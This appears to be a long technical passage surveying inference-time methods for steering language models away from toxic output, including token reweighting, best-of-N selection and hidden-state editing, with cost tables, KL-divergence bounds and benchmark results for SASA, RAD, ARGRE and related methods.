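Rashid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete texts isn't suitable for scoring partial ones. Training on pairs of complete answers determines only how the model ranks complete answers, so two reward models could rank all of those the same way and still score every unfinished sentence differently. A linear classifier has less room for such differences because it scores both kinds of text with the same weight vector, but its training data still don't show which beginnings are promising.

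*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It compares ways of making a model follow its standing instructions, using reward models trained on the same 65,000 preference pairs. ARGS uses a reward meant for complete answers to score partial ones, whereas GenARM learns a reward for each token. GenARM scored 0.18 to 0.55 points higher than ARGS on a five-point scale across all three language models. On the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ARGS scored 3.19, slightly below the unsteered model's 3.25. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of scoring partial text.

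Several methods address the problem. Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on partial texts, and RAD similarly penalises errors on every prefix. Yang and colleagues describe controlled decoding as learning a function that predicts the expected final reward of a partial text, then using it to re-weight the tokens.

This predictor can still be linear. The developer generates many texts with the unsteered model, scores each finished text, and fits a linear regression that predicts the final score from the hidden state at every earlier position. One completion per prefix is enough, because the regression averages over similar prefixes. Generating 100,000 texts of 20 tokens each means generating two million tokens, far fewer than the model processes when embedding two million comments.

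This is also why harmless beginnings can be labelled toxic. If 40% of the texts that start a certain way turn out toxic, then 40% of those prefixes should carry the toxic label, and the regression learns to predict 0.4. The texts must come from the model being steered, because a regression trained on news comments would predict how the people who wrote them tended to continue.

Another approach looks ahead before scoring. IBM's implementation of DeAL, a search method, generates four more tokens by default and scores the longer text. This can reveal that "would" is about to become "would die", but it multiplies the amount of text the model has to generate.

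A further approach corrects the one-step choices afterwards. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models* (2025) deals with hard constraints, such as valid database queries, where choosing an allowed token at each step can lead to a poor result overall. Its remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several texts in parallel, gives each a weight that corrects for the short-sighted choices, and copies the ones with high weights in place of the others. For a reward, the weight of a finished text would be

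exp(β · r(y)) · Q(y) / P(y)

where Q(y) is the text's unsteered probability and P(y) its probability under the token-by-token steering. The correction works only if at least some of the parallel texts are good.

### Computing time and memory

Scoring each candidate takes one extra forward step through the model if the program stores the results for the text so far, as RAD's does. The forward step for the chosen token also produces the logits for choosing the next one. When top-p leaves only one candidate, the program can skip the scoring.

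Ko and colleagues measured these totals:

| Model | Decoding | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT2-Large | Unsteered | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| | SASA | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| | RAD | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | Unsteered | 2.9 | 15.5 |
| | SASA | 3.1 | 17.3 |
| | RAD | 5.6 | 16.7 |

SASA added 38% to the decoding time on GPT2-Large and 7% on Llama-2-7b. The second figure is surprisingly low for a method that runs a 7-billion-parameter model on every candidate, especially as Ko and colleagues didn't reuse stored results. Graphics processors handle several candidates almost as quickly as one, and many steps have few candidates, but the measurements don't show how much either lowered the figure. The timings also put RAD at a disadvantage, since its design relies on reusing stored results. Anyone planning to use SASA at scale would do well to time it on their own hardware.

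RAD added 1.2 GB of memory on both models because its reward model stays the same size. SASA added 0.7 GB on the smaller model and 1.8 GB on the larger one because it runs the candidates through the main model.

A separate scoring head can avoid the extra forward steps. Kim and colleagues train a small network that reads the hidden states the model has already computed and produces one vector, z. The score of candidate v is

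r(v) = zᵀe_v

where e_v is the vector that the model already uses to compute that token's logit. One run of the head therefore scores every candidate. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the time per token from 24.4 to 25.5 milliseconds, or 1.04 times the original. GenARM took 2.80 times as long as unsteered decoding, ARGS 5.13 times and DeAL 16.83 times.

The head needs little compute, but used alone it raised the average score only from 3.25 to 3.43, compared with 3.74 for GenARM. Kim and colleagues reached 3.95 by adding a second signal, the change in each logit when a neutral instruction replaces the real one. That signal requires another run of the main model, which brought the total time to 2.18 times the original.

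Yang and colleagues use a similar design in their recommendation system, where a small head combines the frozen generator's hidden states with a stored vector for each candidate. They have deployed the system on Kuaishou, so the approach can be fast enough for a large live service, although the system generates short item codes rather than sentences.

For SASA, a developer could train such a head to predict the margins that the full method computes. Each ordinary step with 20 candidates provides 20 training examples. Alternatively, Ko and colleagues suggest steering only once every few tokens, which saves time but leaves the tokens in between unchecked.

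### Setting the steering strength

Ko and colleagues tested β at 10, 50, 100, 300 and 500, and IBM's notebook uses 10. These values don't carry over to other methods, because the right value depends on the size of the reward it multiplies. Coroi chose a strength of 30,000 for the always-on penalty and 75 for the thresholded one, while Kim and colleagues got their best results at 0.05.

For SASA, it also depends on the scale of the embedding space. In the three-candidate example, β = 10 would raise C from 10% to only 15% if the margins were ten times smaller, but to more than 99.9% if they were ten times larger. Dividing the margins by their standard deviation within the two groups of labelled texts, √(wᵀΣw)/‖w‖, puts different models on roughly the same scale.

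The number of candidates also matters, because π_m must sum to 1 across them. Suppose one candidate is very toxic and 20 others have equal, higher margins. Each of the 20 then has a π_m of at most 0.05, so steering can reduce the toxic candidate's odds by a factor of at most exp(0.05β), which is 1.65 at β = 10. The probability of "die" fell from 0.03 to 0.003 among 20 alternatives. If those alternatives had equal margins, a drop that large would require a β of at least 47.

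RAD doesn't have this limit, since it scores each candidate separately between 0 and 1. With the same 21 candidates and β = 10, it could reduce the toxic candidate's odds by a factor of up to 22,000. The same β can therefore steer more strongly in one method than in the other.

The KL divergence offers a more comparable scale. Yang and colleagues show that penalising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the reward within a limit on the divergence. The developer can therefore choose a limit and let the program find the β that meets it at each step. In the example, a limit of 0.5 corresponds to a β of about 5.3 and gives probabilities of 18%, 39% and 43%. The limit works better as a cap on a fixed β than as a target, because a target would apply the same amount of steering even to text that needs none.

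The developer still needs to test β on real prompts. Coroi tried ten strengths on 700 prompts that were not in the final test and kept the best. Coroi steered the text with one classifier, Detoxify, and measured the result with another, Perspective. A linear reward also needs a separate classifier for measurement, because raising β will nearly always improve the steering classifier's own score, whether or not people would find the text less toxic. The developer should also track fluency and choose the lowest β that reduces toxicity enough. Kim and colleagues found that a large reward weight made the answers worse.

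### Several attributes at once

Ko and colleagues leave the combination of several attributes to future work, but linear classifiers make the basic version easy. If a_k is the importance of attribute k, the weighted sum of the margins is, apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax,

uᵀg, with u = Σ a_k w_k / ‖w_k‖

The program can add up the weight vectors once, before generation starts, and then steer with u as it would with a single classifier, so generation takes no more computation with five attributes than with one. If two classifiers point in similar directions, as those for insults and obscenity may, the sum counts their shared part twice, so the developer should choose β again after combining them.

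The weights let a user trade one attribute against another without retraining anything. Mañas and colleagues demonstrated this for image descriptions, with one reward for avoiding objects that aren't in the picture and another for mentioning those that are. Their method chooses among 30 candidate sentences, not tokens, but it adds up the rewards in the same way:

| Weight on avoiding absent objects | Descriptions with an absent object | Real objects mentioned |
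|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| 0 | 73.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 32.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 78.6% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 76.0% |

A weight of 0.25 improved on the unsteered model in both respects. Rewarding only the number of real objects mentioned made invented objects much more common, so a developer who steers for one attribute should keep measuring the others.

Coroi let the weights differ between users. Each user had six weights, for categories such as insults, profanity and threats, derived from their ratings of earlier answers. The reductions in toxicity were roughly proportional to the weights (median cosine similarity 0.845, where 1 means exactly proportional). Lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway, so a comparison with shuffled weights is more informative. The real weights matched the reductions better than the shuffled ones did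 (p = 0.0097). The ratings were mainly about helpfulness, so they are a rough guide to what each person finds offensive.

A weighted sum lets a good score on one attribute offset a bad score on another. Suppose one candidate has a margin of −2 for threats and 3 for politeness, and another has 0.2 and 0.3. With equal weights, the first has the higher sum, 1 to 0.5, even though it is a threat. If the reward is the lowest margin instead, the second scores higher, 0.2 to −2. The program still needs only one hidden state per candidate, but it has to compute each margin separately. The thresholds no longer cancel, because they affect which margin is lowest, so each classifier needs its own calibration.

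## Choosing among whole answers and editing hidden states

Token reweighting has to score unfinished sentences, where the linear classifier is least reliable. The program can instead generate several complete answers and keep the one with the highest classifier score, or edit the hidden states during generation to raise that score.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the language model independently writes N answers to the same prompt. The program computes the classifier's margin for each answer's embedding and returns the answer with the highest margin. The classifier therefore only has to score complete texts, like those in its training data.

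Scoring adds almost no computation because generation already produces the hidden states, except for the last token of each answer, which needs one more step through the model. Most of the computation goes into generating the N answers. Best-of-20 processes about as many tokens as SASA does with 20 candidates at every step, but it also has to cache attention keys and values for 20 separate texts. On Llama-2-7b, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token in half precision, so 16 answers of 200 tokens need about 1.7 GB of memory.

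*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional answer brings a smaller gain than the last. If the margins follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77, and the best of 64 averages 2.34.

### How far best-of-N moves the output

There is a simple bound on how far best-of-N can move the output from the reference distribution. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence between the two is

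∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. At a low temperature, the model may repeat itself often, leaving best-of-N few different answers to choose from.

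Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N answers scores higher than a fresh answer at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 94% for N = 16. The classifier assigns these scores, so people might not prefer the best-scoring answer that often.

The divergence looks much larger in the opposite direction, because best-of-16 almost never returns an answer from the lower-scoring half, while the unsteered model does so half the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of N − 1 − log N for this direction, or 12.2 nats for N = 16.

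Token reweighting can move the output much further from the model's usual behaviour than best-of-N can, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.5 nats per token, a 20-token text reaches 10 nats. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 answers to move that far. Best-of-N is therefore safer for preserving the model's usual behaviour but less effective when that behaviour needs to change.

### When every answer is bad

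If all N answers are toxic, best-of-N returns a toxic answer. The table shows how often best-of-16 returns a toxic answer with a perfect classifier and with one whose AUROC is 0.92, like the two-coordinate example in the section on fitting. The rates hold if the margins of toxic and harmless answers follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Toxic share of the model's answers | Best-of-16 is toxic, perfect classifier | Best-of-16 is toxic, AUROC 0.92 |
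|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.002% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 19% | 39% |
| 99% | 85% | 91% |

When 50% of the model's answers are toxic, nearly all the toxicity that remains after selection comes from the classifier's errors, so a better classifier would help more than sampling more answers. When 99% are toxic, even a perfect classifier would need about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a harmless one.

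Ordinary prompts rarely need 16 answers. The program can generate one answer at a time and return the first that the classifier passes. The classifier from the section on testing catches 90% of toxic texts and passes 90% of harmless ones. If every prompt has a 2% chance of a toxic answer, the classifier passes 884 of 1,000 answers, and only 2 of those are toxic. The toxic share falls from 2% to about 0.23%, and the model writes 1.13 answers per prompt on average. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, which needs only a good ranking, this method requires a calibrated threshold.

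### A reward model that reads hidden states

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed test of this kind of reward in best-of-N, using it to select for correct answers rather than low toxicity. The paper first averaged the hidden states over each solution to a set of maths problems, reduced the averages to 50 dimensions and fitted Fisher's linear discriminant, the classifier that SASA uses. On held-out problems, the classifier identified correct solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

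Their full method, SWIFT, uses all the layers and learns which tokens matter. It joins the hidden states from every layer at token t into one long vector, h_t, and computes two weighted sums from it. One is the token's reward, r_t. The other passes through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and becomes the token's weight, g_t. The score of the whole answer is

R = Σ g_t·r_t / Σ g_t

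If three tokens have rewards of 1, 1 and −3 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, SWIFT's score is −2.2, while a plain average would be −0.33. If all tokens had equal weights, SWIFT would be a linear classifier on the average hidden state. The learned weights could also help score toxicity, since a short threat in a long answer could dominate the score, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the long vector joins 33 hidden states (32 layers plus the input vectors) with 4,096 coordinates each. Two sets of weights for it total about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% of the size of the reward models in the comparison, which had about 7 to 13 billion. These parameter counts overstate SWIFT's advantage, because an 8-billion-parameter model has already done most of the computation by producing the hidden states. The real saving is that no second model has to process the N answers.

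For each dataset, Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions with eight answers each, labelled by whether the final answer was right. They tested it on 500 questions with three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models and over N = 4, 16 and 64:

| Task | Best of six existing reward models | Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the task | SWIFT |
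|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH (competition maths) | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

The fine-tuned Eurus model is the fairest comparison for SWIFT, because both were trained on questions from each dataset. The difference on GSM8K is too small to mean much with 500 questions, but the gain on code comprehension is substantial. A larger N can make the answers worse if the reward is poor. On AQuA-RAT, a single answer from Ministral-8B was correct 57% of the time. When the unmodified Eurus model chose among Ministral-8B's answers, accuracy fell to 48% with N = 4 and 27% with N = 64.

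SWIFT does nearly as well with fewer inputs. On the three maths datasets, a version that used only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.5%, compared with 74.6% using all layers. A version that used only the logits averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best existing reward model. The logits-only version could work with a provider that shares logits but not hidden states.

### Between single tokens and whole answers

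The program can also choose among short blocks of text. It generates N continuations of, say, 20 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Mañas and colleagues generate image descriptions this way, with sentences as the blocks.

Block-wise selection helps with the difficult prompts in the first table. Suppose an answer has five blocks, each with an independent 40% chance of being harmless. About 99% of whole answers contain something toxic, so even with a perfect classifier, choosing the best of 16 whole answers gives a harmless one only 15% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 at every block gives a harmless answer more than 99% of the time, and the model generates the same amount of text. The output can also move further from the reference distribution, by up to 1.84 nats per block, or 9.2 nats in total. Beirami and colleagues say that block-wise selection generally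 reaches a similar balance between reward and divergence with an N about ten times smaller.

In practice, blocks aren't independent, so a block with a good score may still lead to a bad answer. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts instead of one. At each block, it extends all of them and keeps the highest-scoring results. But these are often nearly identical, because they tend to come from the same early block.

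Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps partial texts at random in proportion to their weights. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each text's weight by a reward factor after every block and resamples only when a few texts hold most of the weight. It detects this from the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four texts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, about the same as two equally weighted texts.

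A linear classifier fits this scheme well. If the factor after each block is

exp(β · (margin now − margin at the end of the previous block))

the intermediate margins cancel when the factors are multiplied, and only the margin of the finished text affects its total weight. With enough parallel texts, a misleading score on an unfinished sentence then wastes computation without changing which finished texts the method favours. If each factor used the current margin alone, every intermediate error would remain in the total.

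Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report that, with three 7-billion-parameter models, their method beat the strongest sampling baselines by 9.1% to 15.3% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They didn't test toxicity.

Another approach, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call energy-based decoding in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, scores only complete answers but reuses their good beginnings. It starts with the best of four answers, cuts it at a random block boundary and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts the new answer if the score rises. If the score falls by d standard deviations, it accepts with probability exp(−βd), which is 14% for d = 1 and β = 2. It then repeats these steps. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, this raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 8.8 to 44.5. That model has had no training to follow instructions,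 so most independent answers would be poor and best-of-N would be inefficient.

### Raising the score by editing

Editing changes a hidden state instead of choosing among texts. The margin is linear in the embedding, so its gradient is the unit vector w/‖w‖ everywhere. Adding α times this vector raises the margin by exactly α. In the first section's example, the weights were (3, 4), the threshold was 5 and the embedding (2, 1) had a margin of 1. Moving the embedding two units along (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.2, 2.6), which has a margin of 3.

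A higher margin doesn't guarantee better text. If the program edits the last layer, the logit of token v changes by

α · e_vᵀw/‖w‖

where e_v is the vector that the model uses to compute that token's logit. The current text doesn't appear in this expression, so a fixed edit gives every token the same bonus or penalty in every context. "Die" would get the same penalty after "I wish you" as in a sentence about batteries. Editing an earlier layer lets the remaining layers respond to the context, but the margin at the last layer may then rise by more or less than intended.

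The classifier's weights may also be the wrong direction to add, as the section on fitting explained. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, provide a useful test. They compare ITI, which moves hidden states perpendicular to a classifier's boundary and so along w, with CAA, which adds a vector obtained by contrasting the two groups. They also test each with a gate, a linear classifier at each layer that estimates the probability h that the current hidden state is toxic. The new hidden state is

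(1 − h) · original + h · edited

so harmless text stays nearly unchanged. They trained on only 32 toxic and 64 non-toxic sentences, and reduced the embeddings to five principal components before fitting each gate. The table gives the toxicity of the continuations in percent. For each method they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, by more than 3%.

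| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Without the gate, CAA did better than ITI on all three models, which supports using the difference between the groups for editing and keeping w for detection. The gate reduced toxicity in every case. It also prevents edits from damaging unrelated text. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas without the gate, a fairy tale about an old man in a forest turned into text about programming. With the gate, the model continued the story, saying that the old man had many children and loved them. The gate adds negligible computation, about 2d operations for a hidden state with d coordinates.

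### PPLM's gradient step

PPLM was an early version of this approach. Dathathri and colleagues edited the keys and values, the stored results through which later tokens use the earlier text. They write this history as H and the edit as ΔH, which starts at zero. Each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here p(a | H + ΔH) is the classifier's probability that the text has the wanted attribute, α is the step size, and γ controls how much the update depends on the size of the gradient. Although the classifier is linear, the gradient changes from step to step because the edited history passes through the model's non-linear layers before it reaches the classifier. Each update therefore needs a forward and a backward pass to recompute the gradient. With 3 to 10 updates and a final forward pass, each token takes 7 to 21 passes instead of one.

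Dathathri and colleagues found that these updates alone soon produced unrealistic text, so they added two restraints. The gradient includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution, and the program samples from a mixture of the two distributions, proportional to

p_edited^γ' · p_original^(1−γ')

with γ' between 0.8 and 0.95. They also used the classifier to rank several finished texts, so PPLM already combined editing with best-of-N.

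### ARGRE

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these passes with one direct step. Its method, ARGRE, relies heavily on a linear direction, but it isn't purely linear because it uses a small neural network as the reward.

They started with 2,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. For each pair, they subtracted the toxic text's last-layer hidden state at the last token from the non-toxic one's, and took the first principal component of these differences as the non-toxic direction, d₊. They then created seven intermediate versions of each pair by moving the hidden states in equal steps along d₊. They trained a two-layer reward network, which scores every token, to rank each version above the next more toxic one. On LLaMA-7B, toxicity after steering was 18.1% with the intermediate versions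 and about 26.6% without them.

During generation, ARGRE edits the last-layer hidden state h of each new token in two steps:

1. If the reward r(h) is below r̄, the average reward of the non-toxic examples, it adds (r̄ − r(h))·d₊ to h. The edit is larger when the text looks more toxic, and it is zero when the reward is already above average.
2. It takes five small gradient steps that raise the reward further. With a linear reward, these would only continue in a fixed direction.

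The edit comes just before the model computes its logits. Apart from any final rescaling, the first step therefore gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, multiplied by a strength that depends on the text so far. This reweights the tokens without running the candidates through the model.

Xiao and colleagues tested eight models with 355 million to 30 billion parameters on the challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Detoxify. ARGRE reduced toxicity by an average of 62.21% over the eight models, though the paper describes this figure as "up to" 62.21%. The reduction was 87% for OPT 6.7B and 57% to 62% for the other seven. The average reductions for the baselines were 43% for GenARM, 28% for ProFS, which edits the model's weights, and 26% for Re-Control, which takes about 200 gradient steps per token. ARGRE's first step alone achieved 59.6%.

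The reported saving of 47.58% in inference time compares ARGRE with GenARM on LLaMA-30B. The published timings for 128 tokens imply a slightly larger saving of 51%:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---:|
| Unsteered | 8.14 |
| ARGRE, first step only | 8.20 |
| ARGRE, both steps | 9.30 |
| GenARM | 18.94 |
| Re-Control | 58.69 |

ARGRE is 14% slower than the unsteered model, or less than 1% slower without the gradient steps. Its effect on fluency is larger. The average perplexity of its continuations, measured by the original model, rose from 7.3 to 13.0. Some increase is unavoidable on prompts whose most likely continuations are toxic, and ProFS raised perplexity by about as much while reducing toxicity less than half as much. On Wikipedia text, ARGRE raised perplexity by only 0.52 on average, and accuracy on seven question-answering tasks didn't fall.

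The training pairs are a weakness. Xiao and colleagues took them from an existing dataset whose non-toxic texts come from Wikipedia and whose toxic texts come from PPLM, so d₊ may partly represent an encyclopedic style. They also left best-of-N and SASA out of the comparison.

### Which one to use

| | Token reweighting | Best-of-N | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | hidden states of candidates, control of sampling | complete answers | ability to change hidden states during generation |
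| Cost | a forward step for each candidate | N answers | from under 1% extra time (ARGRE's first step) to many passes per token (PPLM) |
| Fluency | worse as β rises | each answer is ordinary model output | worse as the edit grows, unless a gate limits it |

Best-of-N is the easiest method to add to an existing system and the least likely to damage the text. It can even work with a model whose hidden states are private, because the developer can embed the finished answers with a separate open model and fit the classifier to those embeddings. However, this gives up the advantage of reusing the generator's hidden states. The main drawback of best-of-N is that the user can't see the first word until the program has compared the complete answers.

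Token reweighting is useful when a service has to display text as the model writes it, or when harmless answers to a prompt are rare. It needs a classifier that works on unfinished text. Editing hidden states has the same uses and can take much less computation, but many programs for running language models efficiently don't let the developer change hidden states. Editing also needs more testing on unrelated prompts, since a bad edit can affect every token.

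Combining the methods can work better than applying one strongly. If 99% of the answers to a prompt are toxic, best-of-16 fails 85% of the time even with a perfect classifier, because all 16 answers are toxic. If a mild edit or a small β first lowers that share to 80%, best-of-16 fails only 3% of the time.

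## What the experiments found

To test SASA, Ko and colleagues had a language model continue each prompt with up to 20 tokens (about 15 words), then measured the toxicity and fluency of the continuations. The size of the benefit depends on the prompts, the model, the temperature and how one compares SASA with RAD.

### How the tests measure toxicity and fluency

The model continues each prompt 25 times, and Jigsaw's Perspective API gives each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one score above 0.5.

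Both numbers are based on the most toxic of several continuations, so they rise as more continuations are generated. If every continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the toxic rate is 72% with 25 continuations and 14% with three. The toxic rate can also be high when most of the text is not toxic. Unsteered Llama-2-7b had a toxic rate of 97.4% on the hardest prompts. If those prompts were all equally risky, about 14% of its continuations would be toxic, and the share would be higher if the risk varied between prompts.

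Perplexity measures fluency. A larger model reads the continuation and computes the probability of each token given the text before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_n,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_n) / n)

A single odd word can noticeably raise perplexity. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, and replacing one of them with a token of probability 0.0001 raises it to 7.3.

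Perplexities are comparable only when the same model computes them. Ko and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to compute the perplexity of GPT2-Large's text, and Llama-2-70b for Llama-2-7b's. Saglam and Kalogerias also used a larger model from the same family for each model's text, but they tried Qwen3-14B for every family as well. This raised the perplexity of text from the other families by 23% to 58%. Llama 3.1-8B then scored as less fluent than the smaller Qwen3-4B, although it had scored as more fluent when same-family models computed the perplexities.

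Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. One of SASA's published continuations includes "It's not even funny anymore. It's not even cute anymore". *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which tests other methods, also counts distinct words, word pairs and word triples in the output. Ko and colleagues report no such measure, so their results don't show whether SASA makes text more repetitive.

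### The Perspective API and its closure

Perspective's scores have changed over the years. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of updates. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

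SASA's largest comparison table may mix scores from different versions of Perspective, as Ko and colleagues warn, because they copied the results for most of the older methods from earlier papers. In that table, PPLM has an average maximum toxicity of 0.376, compared with 0.327 for the unsteered GPT2-Large. The difference is more likely because an older version of Perspective gave higher scores than because PPLM made the model more toxic. The comparison between RAD and SASA is more reliable because Ko and colleagues report new results for RAD.

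The 0.5 threshold is also hard to interpret because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on data with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If 2% of a model's output is toxic, a text scoring 0.5 would have only a 2% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 about a 16% chance, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated on the balanced data. The scores can still rank two steering methods, but the toxic rate isn't the share of prompts that lead to text most people would find toxic.

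Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher quotas only until February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration and names no replacement, although it mentions that Perspective has inspired other tools.

Once the Perspective service ends, nobody will be able to reproduce SASA's published scores exactly. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which developers can use to check how closely another classifier agrees with Perspective. For a new project, it makes sense to choose a classifier that developers can download and keep unchanged, such as Detoxify.

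### SASA's results on three benchmarks

Ko and colleagues used two sets of sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. One has 10,000 non-toxic openings, and the other, the "challenging" subset, has 1,199 that consistently led several earlier language models to write toxic text. Many of the challenging openings already contain swearing, and some stop just before a swear word. Ko and colleagues also used the first 1,000 of the 23,679 openings in BOLD, which are designed to reveal social bias, and AttaQ, which has 1,402 questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

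The table gives the average maximum toxicity for Llama-2-7b, with the toxic rate in brackets. Both RAD and SASA used a β of 500, the strongest setting in the paper.

| Prompts | Unsteered | RAD | SASA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RealToxicityPrompts, challenging | 0.870 (97.4%) | 0.481 (49.9%) | 0.426 (44.7%) |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.323 (19.0%) | 0.143 (2.7%) | 0.101 (2.1%) |
| AttaQ | 0.468 (37.9%) | 0.264 (8.5%) | 0.142 (1.8%) |
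| BOLD | 0.214 (3.0%) | 0.050 (0%) | 0.023 (0%) |

SASA greatly reduced toxicity in every set, but 45% of the challenging prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25. The AttaQ result covers less than it appears to, because a harmful answer doesn't count as toxic if it is polite.

Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, improved more. On the challenging prompts, its average maximum toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234, and its toxic rate fell from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction and safety training makes the embeddings more informative about toxicity. That's plausible, but the two Llama models also differ in their original training. The paper doesn't test Llama 3.1 without instruction training, which would separate the two explanations.

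SASA worked better on some kinds of toxicity than others. On Llama-2-7b with challenging prompts, it reduced identity attacks by 93%, threats by 92%, insults by 76% and profanity by 59%, as measured by Perspective's scores for each attribute. RAD reduced profanity by almost as much (58%) but threats by much less (68%). Cho and colleagues' single vector had been less effective on threats, perhaps partly because their training data contained few threats.

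Most of the remaining failures in the paper involve swear words. One prompt, a complaint about automated voices, ends with "don't give a", and SASA completes it with a swear word. Perspective also makes mistakes, such as flagging a sentence in which a man apologises for having been a "total douchebag". Ko and colleagues reasonably question whether that sentence is toxic.

#### Adding a word filter

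Blocking 403 offensive words removed much of the remaining toxicity. On the challenging prompts at β = 500, the filter lowered Llama-2-7b's average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 and its toxic rate from 44.7% to 8.0%, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

The filter reduces toxicity moderately but raises perplexity a lot. With the filter and β = 10, toxicity was 0.517 and perplexity was 14.2. SASA alone, with β = 100, reached a similar toxicity of 0.528 at a perplexity of 7.0. A filter can be worthwhile for a service that must never print certain words, but for general use it is better to raise β first.

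#### Men and women in BOLD

Ko and colleagues also compared toxicity on 776 BOLD prompts about American actresses and 776 about American actors. Unsteered Llama-2-7b produced at least one toxic continuation for 6.6% of the prompts about women (roughly 51) and 3.1% of those about men (roughly 24). SASA at β = 500 reduced both rates to zero. RAD reduced them to 0.3% for women and 0% for men.

Some of the imbalance remained in the average maximum toxicity. Before steering, it was 14% higher for women than for men (0.243 against 0.213), and afterwards it was 17% higher (0.027 against 0.023). SASA made toxic text rare for both groups but didn't reduce the proportional gap between them. The test concerns only the people mentioned in a prompt and doesn't cover text written in a minority dialect.

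### SASA and RAD at equal fluency

The same β can steer more strongly in one method than in the other, so it is more useful to compare how toxic their text is at a similar perplexity. The table pairs the closest useful settings, with perplexity in brackets. For AttaQ, it uses the pair that Ko and colleagues highlight.

| Model and prompts | RAD | SASA | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT2-Large, non-toxic | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.191 (10.16) | RAD |
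| GPT2-Large, challenging | 0.383 (10.26) | 0.545 (11.47) | RAD |
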